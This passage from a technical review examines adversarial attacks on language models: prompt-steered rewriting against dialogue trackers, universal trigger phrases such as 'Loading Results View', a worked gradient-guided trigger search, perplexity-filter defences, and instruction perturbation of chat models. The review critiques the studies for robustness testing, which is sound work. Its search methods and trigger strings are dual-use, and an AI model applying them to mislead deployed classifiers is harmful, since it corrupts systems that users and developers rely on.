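| Continuous prompt, minimised loss | 52.0 / 18.2 | 52.8 / 18.4 | 37.4 / 40.6 | 35.8 / 33.3 |

The best attack on TripPy lowered its accuracy from 61.3% to 52.0%. SimpleTOD had the largest drop in the study, from 56.0% to 25.0%. However, the two continuous prompts differ by 12.4 points on SimpleTOD, compared with at most 1.3 on the other three trackers. Dong and colleagues do not explain this difference or report repeated runs, so a tester should reproduce the SimpleTOD result before relying on it.

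The examples transferred well. SimpleTOD and TRADE, which were not used to build them, made errors at least about twice as often as TripPy. These two models were also more sensitive to every other kind of alteration, which suggests that they are generally more fragile. The similar results for TripPy and CoCo are weaker evidence of transfer, because the two trackers share the same design.

Learning the prompt brought surprisingly little benefit over using the template. Except on SimpleTOD, the better continuous prompt lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.6 points more than the discrete one. The benefit may be larger on TripPy, because Dong and colleagues report different figures for the discrete prompt in their results on retraining the tracker. There, the original TripPy has an accuracy of 55.8% under the same attack, and the attack's success rate is 11.3%, instead of 53.6% and 16.0%. The figures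 for every other attack match to within rounding. If 55.8% is correct, the better continuous prompt lowered accuracy by 3.8 points more than the discrete one.

### Does the prompt cause the errors?

Yang's group's attack made it hard to separate the effect of the trigger from that of random rewording. Dong and colleagues help separate these effects with a comparison, "BERT filling without a prompt", in which BERT replaces the same share of words without any misleading text in front. This misled TripPy in 5.0% of cases, compared with 16.0% to 18.2% with a prompt.

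The version without a prompt deliberately uses the least probable of BERT's top 20 suggestions, so the comparison is not perfectly matched. Unlikely words should disrupt a tracker more, which probably makes the prompt's contribution look smaller than it is. The study also does not rule out that random vectors would work nearly as well as the tuned ones. Any unfamiliar vectors might disrupt BERT's word choice, and a further comparison using random vectors would test this.

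Replacing more words also raised the success rate. When the tester replaced an average of one word per request, or 7.7% of the text, the prompt tuned by minimising the loss succeeded in 4.9% of cases. When the tester replaced every eligible word, an average of 4.4 words, or 28.1% of the text, it succeeded in 18.2%. Replacing one word chosen with the prompt was about as effective as replacing four or five chosen without it.

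Prompt length made little difference. When the prompt was tuned to maximise the loss, TripPy's accuracy was 53.3% with five vectors, 53.5% with ten and 54.1% with fifteen. All three prompts had the same training settings, so the longer ones may have needed more training.

### Fluency and meaning

The main results come from replacing every eligible word, which also lowers quality the most. Three judges rated the requests from 1 to 5 on how well they kept their meaning and how grammatical they were. For the prompt-based attack, the judges saw 50 examples at each replacement rate, all of which had misled TripPy. This comparison uses the prompt tuned by minimising the loss.

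| | Words changed | Perplexity | Meaning | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests | – | 173.7 | – | 4.8 |
| Word-level noise | 13.1% | 773.8 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Paraphrase | 74.4% | 352.4 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| Speech disfluency | 30.4% | 270.4 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| BERT filling without a prompt | 28.1% | 221.3 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Continuous prompt, one word on average | 7.7% | 169.0 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Continuous prompt, all eligible words | 28.1% | 177.6 | 3.3 | 3.8 |

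No single setting produces examples that are both the most effective and the closest to normal requests, although Dong and colleagues describe their examples as having both qualities. The version that scores 4.3 for meaning misleads TripPy in only 4.9% of cases, while the version that succeeds in 18.2% scores 3.3. Perplexity barely reflects this loss of quality, rising only from 169.0 to 177.6.

The correct answer can change even when the requested values are kept in place. If BERT changed "I want a cheap restaurant" to "I hate a cheap restaurant", the word "cheap" would still be there, but a tracker that left the price range empty would arguably be right. The lower score for meaning suggests that some successes at the high replacement rate may come from changes like this.

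### Speech disfluency and the asterisk

In their introduction, Dong and colleagues claim that their prompt-based attacks reduce accuracy the most on all four trackers. This is not true of TRADE, whose accuracy fell to 31.7% under the speech-disfluency test but only to 35.7% under the best prompt. They mark the disfluency test with an asterisk to show that it introduces new slot values, which the prompt-based attacks are designed to avoid. The test's self-corrections put a wrong value before the right one, as in the Liverpool example, and the tracker has to identify the correct one.

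The asterisk marks a real difference between the two kinds of attack, but the result still matters. People often correct themselves when they speak, and what they want is usually clear. The judges rated the disfluent requests higher, for both meaning and grammar, than the prompt-based examples with all eligible words replaced. A developer of a voice assistant should therefore take TRADE's failure on the disfluent requests at least as seriously as its results on the prompt-based examples.

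The prompt-based attacks may also introduce new values. A discrete prompt places "expensive" in front of the request, and BERT could copy that word into a blank. Dong and colleagues protect the original values from masking but do not describe a filter to reject replacements that are new values.

### Access needed by each version

With discrete prompts, the attack needs only the tracker's output, as claimed. However, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that building these prompts requires querying the tracker repeatedly, which may be unrealistic in some settings.

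Both continuous versions need gradients from TripPy, because Dong and colleagues tune the vectors with Adam, a gradient-based optimiser. The tester must also insert vectors directly into TripPy's input, which an ordinary text interface does not allow. The version that maximises the loss also requires the correct belief state for every training request. The version that minimises the loss always uses an empty state as its training target, so the tester needs correct belief states only to choose the final prompt by its validation accuracy.

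The continuous results thus describe an attack with full access to TripPy but none to the other three trackers.

### When another test gives a different ranking

A fall in joint goal accuracy can understate how many answers changed, because newly correct answers offset new errors. Paraphrasing lowered TRADE's accuracy by only 0.6 points, yet the paraphrases had a success rate of 14.1%. If that rate is measured over requests TRADE originally got right, TRADE lost about seven points on those requests and must have gained more than six on requests it originally got wrong. *Know Thy Strengths* (Cho, Sankar and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by counting a turn as correct only if the tracker is right on both the original and the altered version.

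They also found that TripPy was not always more robust than BART-DST, a tracker that generates the state as text. Dong et al. had chosen TripPy partly because they considered its type of tracker more robust. On the original dialogues, TripPy scored 62.3% and BART-DST scored 52.5%. When the researchers added speech disfluencies, TripPy was right on both the original and altered versions in only 27.7% of cases, compared with 36.5% for BART-DST. TripPy did better when they replaced names with unfamiliar scrambled ones (16.5% against 9.8%), because it can copy a word it has never seen.

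In Dong's study, by contrast, disfluency hurt TripPy far less than SimpleTOD. Both groups used the toolkit by Liu and colleagues, so the discrepancy is puzzling. The stricter measure cannot explain it, since Dong's figures imply that TripPy stayed correct on roughly 56% of turns. The two groups used different versions of MultiWOZ and may have altered different amounts of the conversation, which would matter because errors accumulate in the belief state.

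### Trackers built on large language models

Large language models can track a conversation without special training. In *Towards LLM-driven Dialogue State Tracking*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested an early ChatGPT model on MultiWOZ 2.2. It got 95.92% of the values right when asked for one slot at a time, but only 81.50% when asked for all 49 at once. The model also tended to answer "none" when the user had given a value, the same error that Dong's second objective is meant to provoke.

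Feng and colleagues attribute 70% of ChatGPT's errors on that dataset to mistakes in the annotations. Dong's group used the earlier 2.1 version, so some of the errors they count against the trackers may also be annotation mistakes.

More recent studies have tested such models with realistic complications. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-User Dialogue*, used a language model to add a second user's remarks to existing conversations and found that tracking accuracy dropped significantly. Lee, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Speak & Spell*, used a language model to imitate speech-recognition errors, such as "a veggie tarian restroom" for "a vegetarian restaurant". These errors damage the words that Dong's method protects. Training on the imitated errors made trackers more accurate in noisy conditions.

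Spoken self-corrections still cause trouble for some systems. In *VocalBench-DF* (2025), a general test of spoken-language understanding, models that process audio directly averaged 0.82 on disfluent speech, compared with 0.97 for people. But a system that transcribed the speech and passed the text to GPT-4o kept its accuracy when speakers corrected themselves, so the weakness that the disfluency test exposed in TRADE is avoidable.

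Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, offer a partial explanation of why a replaced value can mislead a model. They studied eight language models that act directly on the conversation without keeping a separate belief state. When a user changes a value, the old one remains readable inside the model and continues to influence its choice. After the change, blocking the model's access to the old mention still lowered its preference for the old value, but by less than half as much as when that value was current.

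Dong et al. also tested whether the models could choose correctly between two values in pairs of conversations that differed only in a final cue. A model had to get both conversations right, so one that ignored the cue would score zero. Scores ranged from 2.7% for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to 72.1% for a Llama model with 70 billion, and larger models generally did better.

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) describes a related failure in long conversations, where models can repeat a condition the user has set but do not follow it in their answers. The experiments involve only cooperative users, and the paper states that robustness to adversaries needs separate evaluation. None of these studies of large language models uses prompt-steered rewriting. Because Dong's finished examples are ordinary text, a tester could first submit them to a large language model and compare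 the results with those for rewrites that BERT produced without a prompt.

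## Finding one trigger phrase for every input (Xu and Wang)

The attacks by Yang's and Dong's groups produce a new text for every input. LinkPrompt, the method of Xu and Wang, instead adds the same short phrase, such as "Loading Results View", to every input. Earlier researchers knew how to find such phrases, but most of the ones they found were gibberish. Xu and Wang look for words that also fit together.

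### Earlier universal triggers

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, adapted the universal trigger from image recognition, where a single pattern can make a classifier mislabel many pictures. They attacked a BiLSTM to which they had full access, trained on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. They searched for three words that, when placed in front of positive reviews, would make the label "negative" as probable as possible on average. They excluded words from a sentiment lexicon, since a phrase like "awful boring rubbish" would prove little.

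The search returned "zoning tapping fiennes". Putting this phrase in front of positive reviews lowered the model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger lowered it to 46%, and a ten-word trigger lowered it to 13%.

In natural language inference, Wallace and colleagues cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.49% to 0.03% by putting the single word "nobody" in front of the hypothesis. But "nobody" also affects what the hypothesis means. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) objects that universal triggers for inference can change the meaning of the input, so that the model's new answer is correct. It proposes adding a measure of similarity in meaning to the search for triggers.

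The same kind of search can also help a model. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, looked for words that make the correct label more probable. Their best phrase for RoBERTa was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", placed between the review and the blank. With it, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of SST-2 reviews correctly without any fine-tuning, compared with 85.2% for the handwritten prompt "this movie was". BERT improved from 63.2% to 82.3%. Some of the improvement may come from the words that stand for each label, which Shin and colleagues also chose automatically, whereas the handwritten prompt used "terrible" and "fantastic". Even so, the result shows that a phrase that is meaningless to people can greatly help a model.

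Wallace and colleagues needed the victim model's gradients and labelled examples of its task. Lei Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) needed neither in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*. Their method, AToP, blanks out words in ordinary Wikipedia text and searches for triggers that make RoBERTa-large least likely to restore them. They expected these triggers to also mislead classifiers produced by prompt-based fine-tuning, since such classifiers still work by filling blanks. One trigger, "Videos Loading Replay", misled both a fake-news detector and a hate-speech detector.

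Lei Xu and colleagues tested sets of three triggers on six tasks and counted an attack as successful if any trigger in the set caused an error. Their best five-token triggers (a token is a word or a fragment of a word) succeeded on 49.9% of inputs on average. Random words succeeded on about 18%, so the search did better than chance. The gap varies, though, and on SST-2, random five-token phrases succeeded on 33.0% of reviews, against 62.6% for AToP.

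Many of the triggers resemble leftovers from web pages, such as "Email Cancel Send". Lei Xu's group suggest that the model learned misleading associations from web text that had not been cleaned properly before pre-training. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model on cleaner text.

Xu and Wang tested whether the weakness depends on prompt-based fine-tuning. In ordinary fine-tuning, the developer adds a new classification layer and doesn't use the model's ability to fill blanks. Against classifiers trained this way, an adapted version of the five-token search succeeded on about 9% of inputs, barely more than the 7% for random words. Prompt-based classifiers also became more resistant when trained on more examples. Yang and colleagues had argued that classifiers inherit weaknesses from pre-trained models. AToP supports that more directly than their own results do, but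 only for classifiers that fill blanks and were trained on few examples.

| Method | Text used in the search | What the search aims for |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | Labelled examples of the task | A chosen wrong label becomes more probable |
| AutoPrompt | Labelled examples of the task | The correct label becomes more probable |
| AToP | Wikipedia text with blanks | The correct word becomes less probable |
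| LinkPrompt | Wikipedia text with blanks | The correct word becomes less probable, and each word of the trigger becomes easier to predict from those before it |

### How the search chooses a token

RoBERTa's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are more than 100 trillion possible three-token triggers, too many to try them all. The search instead changes one token at a time and uses gradients to estimate which changes are worth trying. Wallace and colleagues adapted this technique from an earlier attack called HotFlip.

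Let *e* be the vector that represents the token now in the trigger, *e′* the vector of a possible replacement, and *L* the loss that the search tries to lower. The gradient of *L* with respect to *e* shows how the loss responds to small changes in each number of the vector. If the loss kept changing at that rate all the way from *e* to *e′*, the new loss would be

$$\mathcal{L}(e') \approx \mathcal{L}(e) + (e' - e)^{\top} \nabla_{e} \mathcal{L}$$

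The last term is the estimated change. To compute it, the tester multiplies each number in *e′* − *e* by the matching number in the gradient and adds up the products. The gradient is the same for every candidate, so one run through the model and back is enough to rank the whole vocabulary.

Suppose the trigger is "Loading Results the" and the tester wants to replace "the". As in AToP, the loss is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct word, and the tester wants to lower it. It is now −2.0, which corresponds to a probability of about 14%. The vectors in this invented example have two numbers, while RoBERTa-large's have 1,024. The vector for "the" is (0.2, 0.1) and the gradient is (−2, 1).

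| Candidate | Vector | Difference from "the" | Estimated change | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View | (0.7, −0.2) | (0.5, −0.3) | −1.0 − 0.3 = −1.3 | −2.4 |
| Teen | (0.9, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.2) | −1.4 + 0.2 = −1.2 | −2.6 |
| film | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.5) | −0.4 + 0.5 = +0.1 | Not computed |

"Film" is predicted to raise the loss, so the tester drops it and shortlists "View" and "Teen". "View" has the lower predicted loss, at −3.3. But the estimate is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a word is a large one, so the tester inserts each shortlisted token and runs the model again. The actual losses are −2.4 for "View" and −2.6 for "Teen", so the tester chooses "Teen". It lowers the probability of the correct word to about 7%, compared with 9% for "View".

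Keeping only the best trigger at each step can discard a slightly weaker one that might have become the strongest after the next replacement. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several triggers. AToP and LinkPrompt both keep five. At each position, from left to right, they build a shortlist of replacements for each of the five triggers, then keep the five best results.

Both methods use 512 text passages in batches of 16, which gives 32 rounds. In AToP the shortlist also has five tokens, so a search for a five-token trigger re-scores up to 32 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 4,000 candidates, a tiny share of the possible phrases. Xu and Wang report that LinkPrompt takes about half an hour to find a three-token trigger, one hour for five tokens and two hours for seven on a single graphics processor.

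AToP and LinkPrompt re-score the shortlist on the same 16 passages that produced the gradient, whereas Shin and colleagues' AutoPrompt uses a fresh batch of examples. The fresh batch guards against tokens that happen to suit only the first one, so this difference may affect the quality of the trigger.

### LinkPrompt's two loss terms

Xu and Wang keep AToP's objective as the first part of their loss. With *D* for the set of passages *x* with their missing words *y*, and *t* for the trigger, it is

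$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(t) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log P(y \mid x \oplus t)$$

The second part rewards triggers whose tokens are easy to predict from the ones before them. For a trigger of *n* tokens,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sem}}(t) = -\frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{i=2}^{n} P(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

The search minimises the weighted sum

$$\mathcal{L}(t) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(t) + \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{sem}}(t)$$

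A larger weight α favours naturalness, and with α = 0 the method is the same as AToP.

In the example above, suppose the average probability in the second term is 0.40 for "Loading Results View" and 0.06 for "Loading Results Teen". With α = 1, the totals are −2.80 and −2.66, so "View" now has the better score. With α = 0.05, they are −2.42 and about −2.60, so "Teen" has the better score again.

The second term is an average of probabilities, so it contributes at most α to the total. At α = 0.05, even a perfectly predictable phrase ranks below a completely incoherent one if the incoherent one makes the correct word just over 5% less probable. Small weights therefore mainly affect the choice between triggers of nearly equal strength.

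The average also lets one very predictable pair of words make up for an abrupt jump elsewhere. One of LinkPrompt's five-token triggers is "Armageddon NASA Goddard unar Exploration". "Goddard" follows easily from "NASA" because it is a NASA research centre, but "NASA" does not follow naturally from "Armageddon". An average of logarithms would penalise that jump much more heavily.

The loss doesn't measure how well the trigger fits the text around it, because the tester fixes the phrase before seeing the inputs. A phrase that continued a film review smoothly would look out of place in a report on the stock market. The joins between the trigger and the input therefore stay as abrupt as they were in AToP. Within the trigger, the words always have the same neighbours, so the search can improve the fit between them for every input at once. The sum starts with the second token because the first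 has no trigger token before it.

### Success on six tasks

Xu and Wang fine-tuned RoBERTa-large to classify sentiment (on SST-2 and IMDB), news topics, hate speech, fake news and fake reviews. For each task they used one handwritten template and one containing only the blank. With the best weight, five-token triggers succeeded on more than 70% of inputs in every task, and on close to 100% for news topics and both sentiment tasks. In each task, at least one weight did better than AToP.

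These figures show that the classifiers are vulnerable, but they overstate LinkPrompt's advantage over AToP. AToP has one setting, α = 0, while LinkPrompt has several, and the best of several uncertain results will tend to beat a single one even if the methods are equally good. The best weight also differs from task to task, so Xu and Wang's attacker, who cannot see the fine-tuned model or its data, could not know which to use. A developer testing their own classifier can try every weight, so for them the highest figure is a fair measure of what could go wrong.

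An attack's success depends heavily on which trigger is used. For the filter experiment described below, Xu and Wang compared LinkPrompt triggers with high and low success rates. Before filtering, the five-token triggers in the high group succeeded on 99.8% of SST-2 reviews, and those in the low group on 51.0%. AToP's rate was 62.6%.

Longer triggers almost always worked better for AToP. LinkPrompt gained less from extra length, and its five-token triggers worked about as well as AToP's seven-token ones. This is a practical advantage because a shorter phrase is easier to overlook.

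### How natural the triggers are

Xu and Wang asked ChatGPT which of two sentences was more natural. Both contained the same input, one with an AToP trigger and the other with a LinkPrompt trigger. Xu and Wang used 300 inputs from each of four datasets. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which ChatGPT chose the sentence with the LinkPrompt trigger.

| Trigger length | News topics | SST-2 | Hate speech | Fake reviews |
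|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 51.85 | 90.42 | 75.90 | 55.23 |
| 5 tokens | 76.82 | 92.80 | 90.78 | 73.51 |
| 7 tokens | 60.71 | 88.05 | 83.34 | 70.45 |

LinkPrompt won more than half the comparisons in every cell, although with 300 inputs 51.85% is indistinguishable from chance. The main problem is that the prompt Xu and Wang print always puts the AToP version first and the LinkPrompt version second. If ChatGPT tends to prefer the second of two options, some of LinkPrompt's wins are due to order rather than naturalness. The large differences between datasets suggest that order is not the whole explanation, because a simple preference for the second sentence should raise all the figures by a similar amount. Repeating the comparisons with the order reversed would show how much it affected the results.

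Xu and Wang's choice of AToP triggers may also have favoured LinkPrompt in the comparison. Their AToP examples include "disorder.[ edit" and "organisers Crimes Against", which come from a set that Lei Xu's group built for templates with the blank at the end. AToP's all-purpose set contains "Videos Loading Replay" and "Details DMCA Share". These are about as readable as LinkPrompt's "Loading Results View" or "Advertisement Copy Paste", even though the search that produced them had no naturalness term. The difference is easier to see in longer triggers. LinkPrompt's "goats VIDEOS Related Crash Video Leaves Teen" at least resembles a run of web headlines, while a seven-token AToP trigger begins with a string of broken characters.

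A second measure compares the meaning of the input with and without the trigger. Xu and Wang convert both texts to vectors with the AnglE model and compute the angle between them. At similar success rates, LinkPrompt's triggers changed the vectors less than AToP's. This is evidence that the input keeps its meaning, but the measure is a poor test of fluency, since an ungrammatical phrase can leave the vector almost unchanged.

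Xu and Wang list as a limitation that people still did not find the triggers natural enough, though they give no ratings. The comparison with AToP therefore suggests that LinkPrompt's triggers are usually less odd than AToP's, but a person reading the text would probably still notice them.

### Transfer to other models

Xu and Wang next took the triggers they had found on RoBERTa-large and tried them on BERT-large, fine-tuned for the same six tasks. The averages below come from their results for each task. The middle column covers every weight they tried, with each weight applied to all six tasks. The last column uses the most successful weight for each task.

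| Trigger length | AToP | LinkPrompt, one weight for all tasks | LinkPrompt, best weight for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 60.8% | 38.4% to 43.9% | 48.0% |
| 5 tokens | 44.9% | 47.6% to 50.0% | 56.7% |
| 7 tokens | 49.1% | 51.8% to 58.4% | 63.1% |

Xu and Wang conclude that LinkPrompt transfers better than AToP on most datasets, especially with longer triggers. This holds for triggers of five and seven tokens, but with three tokens AToP did better on five of the six tasks, even when LinkPrompt used its best weight for each. The exception was news topics, where LinkPrompt scored 56.82% and AToP 49.72%.

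AToP's three-token triggers have a higher average than LinkPrompt's triggers of any length with a single weight, so an attacker who had to choose in advance would have done best with the shorter, cruder triggers.

Much of LinkPrompt's lead over AToP with five-token triggers comes from choosing the best weight for each task after seeing the results. With that choice, LinkPrompt leads by twelve points on average, but with any single weight used on every task, it leads by only three to five. Each of the five weights that Xu and Wang tried was the best on at least one task, so none was clearly better than the rest.

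Xu and Wang used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a larger next-word model. They fine-tuned it for the six tasks and instructed it to replace the blank with one of the label words. The triggers succeeded much more often than random phrases. This result is more convincing than the others in one respect, because Xu and Wang picked the LinkPrompt triggers at random instead of reporting the best ones.

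They could not fine-tune GPT-3.5-turbo in the same way, so they simply inserted five-token triggers, found with α = 0.05, into the inputs.

| | News topics | SST-2 | Hate speech | IMDB | Fake news | Fake reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 68.10% | 92.48% | 68.60% | 86.80% | 54.87% | 58.03% |
| Attack success rate | 62.05% | 23.82% | 39.94% | 51.04% | 64.23% | 39.85% |

The highest success rate, 64.23% on fake news, is also the hardest to interpret, because the model's clean accuracy there was 54.87%, close to chance with two labels. If the model guessed afresh each time, a second attempt without any trigger would get about half of the previously correct answers wrong, which would count as a 50% success rate. The same doubt applies to fake reviews, where the success rate was below 50%. The triggers succeeded least often on SST-2, where the model clearly could do the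 task.

Xu and Wang report results for random phrases on Llama 2 but not on GPT-3.5-turbo, where some of the errors may come from interrupting the input with any phrase at all. The scoring may add more errors. Xu and Wang reused the settings of the Llama 2 experiment, which counted an answer as correct only if the right label appeared among the first five tokens, so a model that began by commenting on the strange phrase would fail even if it then gave the correct label. The IMDB result, with a clean accuracy of 86.80% and a success rate of 51.04%, is the strongest sign of real transfer, but it also needs a comparison with random phrases.

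### Removing the trigger with a perplexity filter

Because the trigger stays in the text, a developer can try to delete it before the classifier receives the input. Lei Xu's group and Xu and Wang both tested a filter that removes one word at a time and measures the perplexity of what remains. If GPT-2 finds the text much more probable without a word, the word probably doesn't belong there. For the word *x<sub>i</sub>* in a text *x*, the filter computes

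$$s_i = \text{PPL}(x) - \text{PPL}(x \setminus x_i)$$

and deletes the word if *s<sub>i</sub>* is above a threshold.

LinkPrompt could have an advantage against this filter. Removing "Console" from "Sega Console Controller" leaves words that fit together no better than before, so the perplexity may hardly fall. A filter that tests words one at a time may therefore leave a coherent phrase in place, even if the whole phrase is unrelated to the surrounding text.

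The table gives success rates, in per cent, before and after filtering. Xu and Wang report the rate after filtering and the change, which together give the rate before filtering.

| | AToP | LinkPrompt, high-success triggers | LinkPrompt, low-success triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, 3 tokens | 52.2 → 27.8 | 52.4 → 31.7 | 30.0 → 25.8 |
| SST-2, 5 tokens | 62.6 → 41.6 | 99.8 → 46.1 | 51.0 → 63.5 |
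| SST-2, 7 tokens | 87.9 → 39.2 | 74.0 → 58.1 | 51.2 → 68.2 |
| Hate speech, 3 tokens | 79.1 → 50.1 | 78.0 → 35.2 | 39.7 → 44.0 |
| Hate speech, 5 tokens | 57.2 → 45.6 | 73.0 → 45.1 | 37.8 → 51.5 |
| Hate speech, 7 tokens | 74.7 → 43.0 | 76.2 → 50.8 | 43.3 → 49.3 |

Xu and Wang average the results for high-success and low-success triggers and conclude that LinkPrompt resists the filter better than AToP. That favourable average depends on the low-success triggers, whose success rate rose in five of the six rows. The success rate of the high-success triggers, which an attacker would prefer, fell by between 16 and 54 points, and in three of the six rows it fell more than AToP's did.

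One possible reason for the rise is that deleting part of a trigger sometimes strengthens it, since the search chose tokens for their effect on the pre-trained model rather than on the fine-tuned classifier. Another is that the filter also deletes ordinary words. On inputs without a trigger, it lowered accuracy by 9.79 points on SST-2 and 15.93 points on hate speech. These errors count as successful attacks even when the filter has removed the trigger. A tester could exclude them by also filtering the unaltered inputs and leaving out those that the filter alone causes the model to misclassify.

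The filter did much better in Lei Xu's experiment, where it reduced AToP's success rate to 8–19% on SST-2 and 12–20% on hate speech, even though an attack could count as a success with any of three triggers. Clean accuracy fell by only 2.5 and 5.0 points. Lei Xu's filter had no threshold and deleted every word whose removal lowered the perplexity at all. A threshold above zero should spare more words and so preserve more accuracy, yet Xu and Wang's version lost about three to four times as much. The two groups must have set up the filter differently in some way that neither paper explains. Xu and Wang's results therefore show that their own filter is a poor defence, but not that perplexity filters in general fail against LinkPrompt.

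### More natural triggers in other work

Song, Yu and colleagues had already looked for natural universal triggers. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020), they generated all the words of a trigger together instead of choosing them one by one, and they report phrases that mislead classifiers and look natural to people. Xu and Wang object that earlier attempts of this kind lowered the success rate or left prompt-based classifiers untested.

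Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, add two constraints to the search by Wallace and colleagues. The words must follow a common grammatical pattern, such as adverb, adjective and noun, and the loss includes the trigger's perplexity under GPT-2. One trigger the method found for making a classifier label positive reviews as negative was "irredeemably disgusting garbage". The lowest accuracy they report on positive SST reviews is 4%, down from 91%.

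This phrase is more natural than "zoning tapping fiennes", but the comparison is unfair because Wallace and colleagues banned sentiment words and Arockiaraj and colleagues allow them. A review that opens with "irredeemably disgusting garbage" and then praises the film is contradictory, and a person might well hesitate over its label. Putting "bad bad bad" in front of the reviews was alone enough to lower accuracy to 38%. Many of these errors are therefore not adversarial examples in the usual sense, since the correct label may have changed.

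The perplexity term also has only a weak effect. Arockiaraj and colleagues multiply perplexity by 0.00005 to bring it to the same scale as the classifier's loss, which ranges from 0 to about 5. Lowering a trigger's perplexity from 1,000 to 100 then changes the total by only 0.045. The term can rule out extremely improbable phrases, but it hardly distinguishes a fluent phrase from a slightly awkward one. The grammatical patterns probably account for most of the improvement in readability.

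Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026), in *FlipJev*, show that a tester can find universal phrases without gradients. They tested Jev, a commercial model that receives a question and a text and returns a probability for each permitted answer. Their search makes small random changes to a phrase, submits the results to the model, and keeps the versions that most raise the probability of the wrong answer. They forbid any word that names the subject of the question, so if the question is whether a news report is about sport, the phrase cannot mention sport. This does more than Arockiaraj's method to prevent the phrase from changing which answer is correct.

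For each of nine datasets, mostly concerned with topics, Xu and Wang used ten documents to search for one phrase, then tested it on others. The phrases changed the answer for 114 of 264 new documents (43%). Without a phrase, or with a neutral note in its place, none of the answers changed. The success rate ranged from 10% on two datasets to 67% on patents.

Some phrases also worked on questions they were not designed for. One phrase, found using full-length scientific papers, changed 90% to 100% of the answers on five other datasets. That was the most successful case, but the average change across all 72 combinations of phrase and new dataset was 18% of answers.

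The design of the test may explain part of this transfer. In all of these topic tests, the correct answer was "yes" and the attack tried to make the model answer "no". A phrase that makes the model more likely to answer "no" to any question would work across datasets regardless of their topics. Testing the same phrases on documents where the correct answer is "no" would show whether they cause errors in general or only make the model answer "no" more often.

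## Testing models that follow instructions

Most of the victim models described so far were trained on examples to do one job, such as labelling film reviews or tracking bookings. A chat model can do the same jobs from a written instruction, without fine-tuning. The tester types "Decide whether this review is positive or negative", adds the review and reads the answer.

When a model follows instructions, testers can alter the instruction as well as the input. A developer usually uses one instruction for thousands of inputs, so a single unlucky wording can spoil many answers. Testers often have less access than with earlier models, because companies that sell chat models rarely reveal parameters or gradients. But testers can also instruct the model to write adversarial examples, including examples aimed at the model itself.

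### Altering the instruction

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, altered only the instruction and left the inputs alone. They first released this test under the name PromptBench. If *P* is the instruction, *δ* the change, *C* the set of permitted changes and *D* a dataset of inputs *x* with correct answers *y*, the attack looks for

$$\max_{\delta \in C} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \mathcal{L}\big(f([P + \delta,\, x]),\, y\big)$$

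Here *L* measures the error of the model *f*, and the square brackets join the instruction to the input. As with a universal trigger, one change has to cause errors on as many inputs as possible.

The researchers adapted seven methods for use on instructions, most of them attacks that others had designed for inputs. They measured the damage by the performance drop rate, which is the share of the original score lost when the instruction is altered. A fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% is a drop rate of 25%. The last column averages this rate over all models and datasets.

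| Level | Method | Change to the instruction | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | TextBugger | Misspells some words | 21% |
| Character | DeepWordBug | Misspells some words | 17% |
| Word | TextFooler | Replaces words with synonyms | 31% |
| Word | BERT-Attack | Replaces words with others that fit the context | 33% |
| Sentence | CheckList | Adds a random string of ten letters and digits | 12% |
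| Sentence | StressTest | Adds an empty phrase such as "and true is true" | 11% |
| Meaning | Translation | Uses an instruction written in another language and translated into English | 22% |

The paper's introduction gives 39% for word-level attacks, but the detailed results support a figure of about a third. The results also vary widely around the averages. For BERT-Attack, the standard deviation is 34 points, about as large as the average, so some altered instructions ruined the model's performance while others hardly affected it.

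The tests covered 13 datasets, with tasks including sentiment analysis, inference, translation and mathematics. Three of the nine models performed too poorly with unaltered instructions to be worth attacking. Among the other six, Vicuna had the largest average drop in performance (69%), followed by Llama 2 (51%), ChatGPT (18%), T5-large (13%), and UL2 and GPT-4 (8% each).

The GPT-4 figure is not comparable with the others. Attacking GPT-4 directly would have cost too much, so the researchers gave it the instructions they had altered to mislead ChatGPT. Altered instructions generally transferred poorly between models. Whatever the method, those made for ChatGPT lowered T5-large's scores by at most 5% and UL2's by at most 8%. GPT-4 may have done well only because the instructions were not tailored to mislead it.

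Kaijie Zhu and colleagues describe the altered instructions as imitations of mistakes that users might make. Each typo or synonym is plausible on its own, but the attack tried many and kept the most harmful. This search took about 100 passes through the dataset on average. Users don't select their typos this way, so the drops in performance show how much harm an unlucky wording can do, and an ordinary slip would usually do less.

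Adding three worked examples to the instruction reduced the average drop from about 33% to 21%, probably because the examples still show what the task is when the instruction is garbled.

### Asking a model to fool itself

Researchers also test chat models on ready-made adversarial inputs. The best-known collection, AdvGLUE, contains altered texts for standard language tasks such as sentiment analysis and inference. These texts came from attacks on models of the BERT family and were filtered for quality. A later collection, AdvGLUE++, uses attacks on open chat models such as Vicuna. Both take little effort to use, but they measure how well attacks on some models transfer to others. A new model may score well because it is robust or because its weaknesses differ from those of the attacked models.

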